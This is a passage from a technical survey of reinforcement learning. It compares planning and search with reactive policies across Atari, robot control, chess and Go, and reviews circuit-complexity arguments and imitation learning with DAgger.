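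By 2026 the benchmark no longer showed a clear advantage for either approach. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) again reported superhuman scores with search. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reported a new best IQM for a system with a learned world model. A few months later, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reported a Q-learning method with a higher IQM and median than all the systems it was compared with, several of which learn world models.

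One of those was DreamerV3, the best-known system that trains a policy on imagined experience. Like SimPLe, it plans in the background and does no search when it acts, but it imagines compact internal states instead of full screens. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists it with an IQM of 0.54, ahead of SPR at 0.43. BBF was well ahead of both. Even with a training setup that used less compute and a harder version of the games, BBF needed only half the usual amount of play to pass the scores that Schwarzer and colleagues gave for Dreamer and other recent world-model systems.

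### Which uses of search matter in MuZero

EfficientZero and BBF differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of planning. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studies a single planner, MuZero, by switching off its uses of search separately. The eight test tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid).

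MuZero's network converts what it observes into an internal state. Given that state and an action, it predicts the reward and the next internal state. It also estimates which actions are promising and how valuable each state is. Before each move, the search runs a fixed number of simulations, 50 in most of these tasks, and each adds one imagined state to a search tree. The search then recommends the actions it visited most often.

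MuZero then uses the recommendation for three purposes. It trains the policy to imitate it, it follows it while playing to collect data, and it follows it again in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues compared five versions, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%:

| Version | Policy learns from | Search picks actions in training | Search picks actions in the test | Median score |
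|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One-step lookahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step lookahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn and data | Full search | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Planning during training closes about four fifths of the gap between the one-step version and the full system. The version that scores 90.3% uses a reactive policy in the test, so banning search only then would have lowered the full system's performance by about a tenth. The loss was small on most tasks but large on Acrobot and Go.

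Search helped training by giving the policy better targets and by collecting better data, since a system that acts well reaches situations that a weaker one never would. The better targets mattered more in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, while the better data mattered more in the other five tasks. In Hero and Minipacman, results were best when search only collected the data, so learning from deep search was harmful there.

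A search tree only two steps deep still produced reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go, the two tasks that seem to need the most careful thought. In the final test, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the usual, smaller number. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator, extra search gained only about 2 points.

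They also tried a breadth-first search, which examines every action regardless of how likely the policy is to take it. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. Since the simulator makes no errors, the problem had to be unreliable value estimates for actions that the policy rarely takes.

These percentages don't measure the efficiency tax directly. The one-step version still learns a model and uses it to look one step ahead, so it isn't model-free. The scale also compares MuZero only with weaker versions of itself, and a model-free system designed to work without search might do much better than 46.7%. Most of the scores come from long training runs, though Hamrick and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the reward lost during training.

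### When search makes a robot worse

Simulated robots have continuous controls, so a planner can't list every possible action. TD-MPC2, a leading planner for such tasks, samples many short action sequences, some random and some generated by its policy. It scores each sequence by adding the rewards its model predicts over three steps to an estimate of the final state's value. It then samples again near the best sequences. After several rounds, it selects a sequence, carries out the first action, and repeats the process at the next step.

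MR.Q has a similar network and also learns to predict the next state and reward, but it uses these predictions only during training, to shape the network's internal description of the world. A policy picks the actions without searching.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) used this similarity in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adding TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removing it from TD-MPC2. They compared the versions with and without search on twelve tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, where each task is scored up to 1,000. Search lowered MR.Q's score on all twelve tasks, by about 220 points on average. It improved TD-MPC2 on eleven of the twelve, with an average gain of about 90 points.

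The accuracy of the models doesn't explain the difference. MR.Q predicted the next state more accurately than TD-MPC2 on nine of the twelve tasks. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, MR.Q's predictions of total reward were off by about 4 points and TD-MPC2's by about 41, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. But on five tasks from another collection, Gym, search helped TD-MPC2 on one and hurt it on four.

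Chang and colleagues blame overestimation bias, which plain Q-learning also has when it takes a maximum over noisy estimates. A search chooses among many more candidates, so it is even more likely to pick one whose estimate is too high.

Experience usually corrects such errors. The system tries the overrated action, receives less reward than expected and lowers its estimate. This correction works less well in TD-MPC2, and in MR.Q with search added. Their value functions are trained as if the policy will choose the next action, because running a search for every training example would take too much computation. In the environment, though, the search chooses the actions. The system may seldom try the actions its policy would choose, so its estimates of their value can stay too high.

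The measurements fit this explanation. Adding search to MR.Q increased overestimation in nearly every environment, and search helped only on the task with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated most on the tasks where it did better without search.

Their remedy is MRS.Q, a new version of MR.Q that searches three steps ahead but trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their ten estimates. Suppose a robot has often tried one action, and its estimates for that action run from 9 to 10. Its estimates for an action it has never tried run from 4 to 18, with an average of 11. A search that used averages would pick the untried action, but MRS.Q compares the lowest estimates, 9 and 4, and picks the familiar one.

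Chang and colleagues trained each system for a million steps. Gym scores are relative to an older model-free method, and the other scores are in thousands of points. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, which has many more joints to control in the version with hands.

| System | Searches | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
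| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Good search nearly doubled the score on the humanoid with hands. It made little difference on Gym, and the system without search did slightly better on the DeepMind tasks. A developer who gave up search would therefore lose much performance only on the humanoid, the most complicated body.

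### Searching with a perfect model

Search can fail even when the model and the value function contain no errors at all. Chang and colleagues show this with a chain of states. In each state, one action moves the system a step along the chain, and every other action sends it to a dead end for good. Only the end of the chain gives a reward. The planner samples m random sequences of n actions, and with A actions to choose from, only one sequence in Aⁿ avoids the dead end. The chance that the planner finds it at least once is

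1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the chance is about 0.63 at a depth of three steps and about one in ten million at a depth of ten. Improving the model would not help, because it is already perfect.

A system without search would easily succeed here by taking the highest-valued action at each step, because the correct value function gives a positive value to the right action and zero to the rest. The planner fails because it samples actions without using these values.

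Real planners such as TD-MPC2 and MuZero use a learned policy to suggest actions, which makes good sequences much easier to find than sampling blindly does. But the suggestions are only as good as the policy, and Chang and colleagues think this is partly why planners for continuous control usually look only about three steps ahead.

### The current case for planning

*Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) makes the best current case for planning in simulated robotics. Its system, EfficientTDMPC, builds on BMPC, a relative of TD-MPC2 that trains its policy to copy the planner. Across 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 14 from HumanoidBench with hands, EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final average score with 57% fewer environment steps. Training took about the same time per step, at 47 minutes per 100,000 steps compared with 45 for BMPC.

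Most of the improvement comes from making the planner less likely to choose a plan because its value was overestimated. EfficientTDMPC plans six steps ahead instead of three. It estimates a plan's value after one step, after two, and so on up to six, then averages the results so that one inflated estimate at the end can't decide which plan is chosen. It also averages over four learned models, because a plan that scores well due to an error in one model will probably score worse in the others. When Evers and colleagues added only the averaging over models to BMPC, its average score over the course of training rose by 22% with four models and 33% with eight.

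Caution about uncertain values generally helped only on tasks where an episode can end early. Chang and colleagues similarly found that taking the lowest of ten estimates made little difference on the DeepMind tasks, where episodes never end early.

The 57% figure compares two planners, so it doesn't measure how much a system gains by planning at all. Evers and colleagues also compared EfficientTDMPC with other recent systems, including the model-free SimbaV2. Over the first half of training, EfficientTDMPC's average score was more than 45% above the previous best. The comparison probably understates its lead over SimbaV2, which was scored on the easier HumanoidBench tasks, without hands.

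### What else differs between the systems

How often a system trains on its stored experience can matter more than whether it plans. BBF has an IQM of 1.045 with eight updates per action, but scored 0.84 when Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) ran it with two in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. That difference is about eight times the gap between BBF's 1.045 and EfficientZero's score. EfficientZero makes 1.2 updates per action, but each uses eight times as much data as one of BBF's, so the two systems reuse their experience at similar rates.

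van Hasselt and colleagues count replay as a kind of planning, because they define planning as any use of extra computation to improve behaviour without new data. By that definition BBF plans too. By the more common one it does not, since replay never predicts the result of an action that the system didn't take.

Network size has a less consistent effect. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the networks to four times the standard width, BBF improved but its predecessor SR-SPR got worse. When Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's network about five times larger still, its IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72. They then divided a similar number of parameters among five separate networks and averaged their value estimates, which raised the IQM to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation as BBF. This system is model-free, but if a planner had beaten BBF by the same margin with the same amount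 of computation, the result would have looked like evidence for planning.

The value of learning from less data also depends on how much computation it takes. Chang and colleagues say that MRS.Q needs substantially more computation than MR.Q, because it searches at every step and maintains ten value functions. On a physical robot, where practice is slow and may cause damage, the extra computation could be worthwhile. In a fast simulator, a developer might do better to run MR.Q for longer. SimPLe's advantage over one standard model-free method had disappeared by 500,000 steps.

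The choice of tasks may hide some of the benefit of planning. Kaiser and colleagues picked their 26 games because SimPLe or Rainbow could make some progress on them within 100,000 actions. This excludes games where finding the first reward takes long and careful exploration. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments require little reasoning.

Prediction as a training task is the hardest thing to separate from planning. As in linear control, a system learns more from each step if it has to predict the whole next state, especially in games where the reward is nearly always zero. EfficientZero lost more than half of its mean score without this task. BBF, which never searches, also became substantially worse when Schwarzer and colleagues removed the prediction task. A developer who banned search could keep this part of the benefit, but the system would still have learned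 a good deal about the consequences of its actions.

No experiment here varies only search while keeping everything else at its best setting. The comparison between MRS.Q and MR.Q comes close, but MRS.Q has ten value functions and MR.Q has two, and the main tests of the number of value functions all use search. A system with ten value functions and no search might therefore achieve some of the gain from 0.31 to 0.58 on the humanoid with hands.

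## How much performance is lost when search at decision time is removed?

A strong chess program that stops searching loses several hundred rating points, enough that it would score less than 10% of the points against a previously equal opponent. In Go the loss can exceed a thousand points. Better networks have recovered a good part of this strength in chess, so the loss there seems reducible rather than fixed. Theoretical results suggest that making up for the lack of search would be infeasible in some other tasks, although the strongest of these results depend on unproved conjectures.

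### Short rules and hard answers

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but nobody has written down the best move in every position. A planner can store the rules and work out each move when it needs one, while a reactive policy has to contain the moves themselves or some compact way of computing them.

One way to measure how compact a function can be is by the circuit needed to compute it. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a string of bits into an answer. Each AND or OR gate here may take any number of inputs. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. A circuit design is shallow here if its depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and its size grows only polynomially. AC⁰ is the class of functions that shallow circuits can compute.

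Such a circuit can easily check that 1,000 lights are all off, using 1,000 NOT gates and one AND gate. But Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no shallow design can check whether an odd number of lights are on.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) used this fact to build a small environment in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a row of n lights, each action switches two of them, and the agent is rewarded when all the lights are off. A shallow circuit can compute both the effect of an action and the reward. But switching two lights never changes whether the number of lit lights is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only if that number is even. A circuit that computes the value of a state therefore has to tell odd from even, which a shallow circuit can't do.

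They proved the same separation for a broader family, in which a pointer moves along a row of bits and the system can flip the bit it points to. The system gets the reward only if the row matches a target. Each correction takes a step, so a state's value depends on how many bits are wrong, and shallow circuits can't count them.

In both environments, simple rules are enough to behave well, even though the value function is hard to compute. With the lights, the system can pick any two that are on and switch them off. With the pointer, it can flip the current bit if that bit is wrong and otherwise move on. A reactive policy that follows these rules loses no performance, so neither result shows that removing search makes a system perform worse.

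Another objection, from *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023), is that the gap Zhu and colleagues found is less relevant to deep learning because an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers can compute the value function in the pointer environments. Circuits in TC⁰ can compute it too. This class is slightly richer because it also has majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

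### When the policy is hard too

Feng and Zhong built an environment where the best action itself is hard to find. The system sees a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". It can give up immediately for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Otherwise, it sets the variables to true or false one at a time and gets a reward of 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

The rules are still simple, because a shallow circuit can check each clause and then combine the results. But the right first move depends on whether any setting of the variables satisfies the whole formula, which is the 3-SAT problem. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computing the best policy or the value function is therefore at least as hard as solving 3-SAT.

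A planner also faces this difficulty. It has the rules, but it may have to try every setting of the variables, and each additional variable doubles the number of settings. A computer can get through the billion or so settings of 30 variables fairly quickly, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ settings, which is far too many to try.

A planner's advantage is clearest in the case with 30 variables. Feng and Zhong use as many clauses as variables, so each of the 90 places in the formula has 60 possible entries, which gives about 10¹⁶⁰ formulas. A planner needs to solve only the formula it is given, but a reactive policy must work for all 10¹⁶⁰ or so. That is too many for a table, so the policy needs a compact computation that is always correct. If the formula never changed, the planner would have no advantage, because the best policy would be a list of at most 31 moves.

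In a second class of environments, the model and the policy are both simple and only the value function is hard to compute. The state is a diagram of a logic circuit in which every gate's output starts blank. Each action picks a gate and fills in its output if the gate's inputs are already known. The agent receives the reward if the final gate outputs 1. A good policy works through the gates in order, but predicting the reward before starting requires working out the result of the entire circuit. This problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and researchers generally believe that such problems need many sequential steps.

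A system that chose its actions by predicting their values might perform poorly in this environment, while a policy trained to fill in the next available gate would do as well as any planner. The performance lost by removing search therefore depends a good deal on what the replacement has to compute.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The results of Zhu and colleagues need no unproved assumptions, because the 1984 theorem about odd and even numbers has been fully proved. Feng and Zhong also prove that the policy and value are NP-complete in the first environment, that the value is P-complete in the second, and that shallow circuits can compute the rules of both.

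Their claims about neural networks depend on unproven assumptions that most theorists believe. If TC⁰ ≠ NP, a network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can't represent the best policy for the formula environment. The corresponding claim about the value function in the second environment assumes that TC⁰ ≠ P. The belief that no algorithm solves 3-SAT quickly in every case likewise depends on P ≠ NP, which is also unproven.

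In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as a long-recognised "warmup" for P ≠ NP. The proof does not settle the conjectures that Feng and Zhong rely on. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, nobody yet knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can count the solutions to an NP problem.

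Both teams also tested whether real control tasks show the same ordering. They trained agents to control simulated bodies, then trained small networks to reproduce the environment's dynamics, its rewards and the agent's value function. The value function was the hardest to fit in all five tasks that Zhu and colleagues tried. Feng and Zhong used four tasks and also fitted the policy, whose error fell between those of the model and the value function at every network size. This evidence is modest because the policies and values treated as the best came from trained agents and were only approximations, and because fitting error doesn't measure how much reward a system would lose by using the fitted function.

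### Copying Stockfish

Chess allows a more direct measurement, because researchers can train a network to reproduce a strong planner's judgments, which is a form of distillation. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this on a very large scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine.

The ChessBench dataset is based on 10 million human games from the website Lichess. These games contained about 530 million different positions. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken 8,864 days without parallel computing.

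Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. Given a chess position and a proposed move, the network predicts which of 128 bands Stockfish's estimate of the move falls into. It scores every legal move this way and plays the best one, without ever generating the opponent's replies. It also can't rely on memory, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before.

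They also entered two other programs, each with and without search. AlphaZero is DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same principles. Each has a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that estimates who is winning. With search, both programs ran 400 simulations per move. Every pair of players met in 400 games, which gave these Elo ratings:

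| Program | Policy network alone | Value estimates alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| ChessBench network (270 million) | – | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

Elo ratings predict results. A player rated D points below its opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. The ChessBench network is 412 points below its teacher, so it should score about 9 points in 100 games. Leela's policy is 566 points below the version with search and should score about 4. AlphaZero's policy, 693 points down, should score about 2.

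The first of these figures understates the network's disadvantage. Stockfish searched each legal move separately for 50 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds per position. When it put the same 1.5 seconds into a single search of the position, its rating rose to 2935. The network should score between 2 and 3 points in 100 against that version. This is arguably the better comparison, because the efficiency tax is measured against the best planner given the same resources.

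The middle column still includes some planning. A player that relies on a value network has to try each legal move, evaluate the resulting position and choose the one that is worst for the opponent. This one-move search recovers 126 of the 566 points that Leela loses without search, and 215 of AlphaZero's 693. The ChessBench network is closer to a reactive policy because it takes the move as an input and never constructs the next position, but it still compares about 20 or 30 scores before it plays.

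Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between programs, because the ChessBench network receives only the current position, while the others receive the game's history, which helps them avoid draws by repetition. Leela's policy network also isn't designed to play alone. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), it is trained to predict the share of search visits each move received, and its output guides what the search examines. The same paper studies signs of look-ahead inside the network itself, so "without search" here means only without the explicit search procedure.

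### The grandmaster rating

The 270-million-parameter network also played blitz, a fast form of chess, on Lichess. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues used the lower rating to anchor their tournament scale.

The paper suggests three explanations for the difference of almost 600 points between the network's ratings against humans and against programs. Humans often resign when they are clearly losing, but programs play on, so the network has to finish the game, which it does poorly. Humans and programs on Lichess also rarely play each other, so a given rating may mean different things in the two groups. Finally, a chess master who looked at the games thought the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than humans do.

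The network's trouble finishing won games comes from its training data. When Stockfish finds a forced win, it outputs the number of moves to checkmate instead of its usual score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all these wins as a 100% chance of winning, whether they took three moves or fifteen. The network therefore isn't trained to favor the faster win, and it may switch between winning plans without completing any. They corrected this with a little search. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, they checked the position with Stockfish and, if its evaluation confirmed the win, played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The network therefore had a planner's help in converting winning positions, though it had to reach them without search.

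*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for chess networks that play without search. Online ratings are well above face-to-face ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where a human has time to calculate. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the only recorded result away from online play, a short match in which a later Leela network without search won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

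Ratings also depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same three ChessBench networks against Stockfish and got 2403, 2584 and 2505, which puts the middle-sized network ahead of the largest. A fifty-point gap between networks from different tournaments therefore means very little, though gaps of several hundred points within one tournament are reliable.

### Better networks without search

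Larger networks played better in the ChessBench tournament, with ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299 from smallest to largest. The last step doubled the number of parameters and added 40 points. If every further doubling also added 40, the network would need about ten more to match its teacher, making it roughly a thousand times larger. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether more scale would close the gap or whether new ideas will be needed.

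More layers helped up to a point. In smaller experiments that varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters the same, accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 55% with two layers to 80% with eight and 81% with sixteen, then fell slightly with thirty-two. A search consists of repeated steps, and a network can carry out only as many steps in sequence as it has layers, so one might have expected additional layers to keep helping.

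A better-designed network needed much less computation than a larger one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) presents a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns how squares relate to one another, such as being a bishop's move apart. Its policy reached 2347 using about a thirtieth as much computation per move as the largest ChessBench network. Even a version with 6 million parameters reached 2105, far above AlphaZero's policy.

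*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design further. Its 191-million-parameter network was rated 2374 when it played its policy's first choice and 2466 when it compared the values of the positions one move ahead. These ratings have the same anchor as those in the ChessBench tournament, where AlphaZero was rated 2470 with 400 simulations per move. On this rough comparison, a player that looks only one move ahead now performs about as well as AlphaZero did with a real search.

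The planners improved as well. When Monroe and colleagues put the new network into the full Leela program, it gained over 100 points against a version with an older network of similar size, and it later won several major computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish. But the same change of network raised the rating of the policy playing alone by 278 points. So the gap between playing with and without search probably narrowed, although rating differences also tend to shrink among the strongest engines because they draw so many games.

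A "searchless" network can use as much computation per move as a small search. The largest ChessBench network evaluates every legal move, which takes about 427 billion arithmetic operations each time it plays. Chessformer's network uses 7.6 billion for one evaluation, so a developer could search about 56 positions with it using the same computation as one ChessBench move.

All these networks learned from planners. The Chessformer network trained on games in which an earlier Leela examined 600 positions before every move, and the ChessBench network trained on Stockfish's searches. Monroe and colleagues found that the type of network the teacher used in its search made almost no difference to the student, which suggests that the student's skill depends mainly on how well the teacher plays. Ruoss and colleagues think a student trained this way is unlikely to become much stronger than its teacher.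 A developer who also gave up planning in training would lose the source of most of this skill.

### Where the copies still fail

The remaining weakness is clearest when a position requires exact calculation. Miłosz and colleagues tested a Leela policy network of the Chessformer type on positions with a forced checkmate, where it had to choose a winning move at every turn until the game ended.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
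|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Part of this decline occurs because a longer solution gives the network more chances to make a mistake. But the network gets the last one or two moves right almost every time, so most of the failures must come earlier, when checkmate is still far away.

In 71% of the network's failures on tactical puzzles, the winning move was its second choice. A search limited to the network's top two moves would at least have included the winning move in those cases.

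Miłosz and colleagues suspected that part of the loss came from training the network to imitate a search. A search spreads its visits over several moves to find the best one, so the visit counts are a noisy guide for a player that must choose at once. The training games also come from a stronger player that searches, and a player without search reaches different positions. To correct both problems, they trained the network further through self-play without search, rewarding it for game results.

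The gain was about 17 Elo points, plus or minus 8. In a direct match of 1,000 games, the new version scored 52%. Accuracy on four-move checkmates rose from 77% to 81%. The new version was the best of many training runs, so the true gain may be smaller.

This additional training lasted only 2,000 steps with 1,024 positions each, or about 2 million positions, whereas Monroe and Chalmers had trained their largest network on 500 million complete games. The experiment shows that the mismatch with search is hard to fix with so little training, but it doesn't show how strong a network could become if someone trained it for searchless play from the start on a comparable amount of data.

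Puzzle accuracy can be a misleading measure of playing strength, because most positions in a game have no spectacular winning move. As a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of the network only on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, by far the best in the study, but it lost about 258 Elo points in actual games. The discrepancy was milder for the ChessBench network, which solved 95.4% of its test puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search at 95.6%, but was 171 points weaker in the tournament.

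### The gap grows with the amount of search

There is no single figure for what search is worth, because a developer can always search for longer. These results compare programs with and without search:

| Program | Game | Search per move | Elo gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessLFM | Chess | 30 times the usual time | about 310 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 400 simulations | 566 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 400 simulations | 693 |
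| Small self-play engine | Chess | 100,000 searches | 1,593 |
| KataGo | Go | 8 simulations | about 325 |
| KataGo | Go | 512 simulations | about 1,762 |

The first row comes from *CHSM8*, where search raised the time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes the self-play engine, for which search mattered far more than network size. The engine's policy alone scored 1658, and the deepest search raised this to 3251, though the final tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network, distilled from the main one, still reached 2873 with the same number of searches.

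*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates how well KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays with different amounts of search. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. With eight simulations per move, it ranks among the top 500 players in the world, and with more than 128 it plays better than any human. Between 8 and 512 simulations, each doubling adds about 240 rating points. The estimates for play with search are based on games between versions of KataGo and on the searchless version's rating against human opponents, so they could be off by a fair amount.

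AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 predecessor of AlphaZero, shows the same pattern in a more extreme form. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it ran 1,600 simulations for each move and trained one network to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network then guided the next round of searches. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for the complete program and 3,055 for the network alone. By the Elo formula, the network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the complete program. Nobody can check that prediction, but the network was clearly far weaker, even though it was trained throughout to imitate the complete program.

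How much search adds also depends on how good the policy is without it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides. On a 13-by-13 board, a trained policy with search won between 81% and nearly 100% of its games against the same policy without search. But a different policy that used a heuristic, also without search, beat the trained policy in every game. Someone who saw only the first comparison might have blamed the missing search for a weakness that a better policy could fix.

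### Trading training for search

A developer can compensate for less search by training more. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero-style systems on Hex boards of different sizes and tested them with different amounts of search. Each tenfold increase in training computation could reduce the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, at the same level of performance, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

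At that rate, cutting the computation used in play to a sixty-fourth would take about 34 times as much training. The extra training would be small relative to the search it saves if the system plays billions of games, but large if it plays only a few, because training happens once and search runs at every move.

Jones had thought computation during play was much "cheaper" than computation in training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. His explanation is that search has to improve only the current decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions that might come up. The difference between solving one 30-variable formula and being ready for 10¹⁶⁰ of them is an extreme case of this. Hex positions have much more in common than arbitrary formulas do, so what a network learns from one position helps with many others.

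The relationship was smooth over the range that Jones tested. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of his data, in which the amount of search varied during play but not during training. The curve accurately predicted results beyond the points used to fit it. Jones cautions that the pattern may be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules. No one has established a comparable relationship for chess at the level of the best engines.

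### A ceiling or a price?

A large enough network could play chess or Go perfectly without search, because each game has a finite number of positions and some function gives a best move in every one. This is consistent with the circuit theorems because they describe how the required size grows as the problem gets larger, and a chessboard is fixed at 64 squares.

The practical evidence also suggests that removing search raises the amount of training needed to reach a given strength, but does not impose a hard limit on strength. On roughly the same scale, the ratings of policies that play their first choice have risen from 1777 with AlphaZero's network to 2374 with Chessformer, which improved through better design and more training, without searching during play. In Jones's Hex experiments, additional training kept replacing search until no search was left, whereas a hard limit on what a policy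 can absorb from a planner should have stopped this earlier.

The loss grows steeply, though, for long exact calculations such as five-move checkmates, and a planner with the same network can usually improve further by searching a little longer. A developer competing directly with planners without search would therefore stay behind as long as there is room to play better. In a small game where the planner is already close to perfect, the policy can match it.

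Removing search may effectively cap performance on tasks like the formula environment. If the conjectures hold, a network with a fixed number of layers would need to grow faster than any polynomial as the formulas get longer. The planner's computation also grows very quickly, so its advantage is greatest in a middle range, where each case is small enough to search but the cases are too numerous and varied for a policy to learn a shortcut.

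## How far can a system get by imitation alone?

A system that only copies can usually perform almost as well as its demonstrator, and it often needs far less data than a system that learns by trial and error. A 2024 result shows that when the system chooses among a fixed set of actions, small copying errors need not build up badly over long tasks, contrary to what theorists used to think. They can still do so in physical control. Doing much better than the demonstrator is harder, and the known methods work only under fairly narrow conditions.

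### How copying errors build up

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only on situations that the demonstrator encountered. Once the policy is acting, its own actions determine which situations come next. If a cloned driving policy drifts towards the kerb, it gets a view of the road that a careful demonstrator never recorded. It is more likely to make a second mistake there, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

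Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse an imitator can do than its demonstrator. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task lasts H steps, the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters. The imitator's expected total loss then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most H²ε. The first mistake can happen at any of the H steps, with a chance of at most ε at each, and it can ruin up to H remaining steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the extra loss is at most 10 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, so it no longer rules out failure at every step.

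The square reflects how mistakes can actually build up, not just a weakness of the proof. In an example from Kääriäinen, a system predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. If its error rate is 1 in 1,000 when it sees the correct previous item, it should average 0.1 mistakes in 100 items. When it has to rely on its own previous answers, it can average about 4.7.

Ross and colleagues fixed the problem with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts by training a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the demonstrator records what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. The policy is therefore also trained on examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

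The extra cost over H steps is now about uHε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver can correct any slip at a cost of 3, and the learner errs once in 1,000 steps, the extra cost over 1,000 steps is about 3 instead of 1,000. But if one slip can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as H, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the old one.

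In the racing game Super Tux Kart, plain cloning of a human player did not improve with more data, because the extra laps all looked alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart stopped falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free. DAgger fixed this too, and the Mario trained with it covered about 3,000 units of a stage roughly 4,250 long.

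DAgger requires the demonstrator to stay available and give advice about situations they would never have entered. This is expensive or impossible for many tasks, and most developers still use plain cloning.

### A better bound for plain cloning

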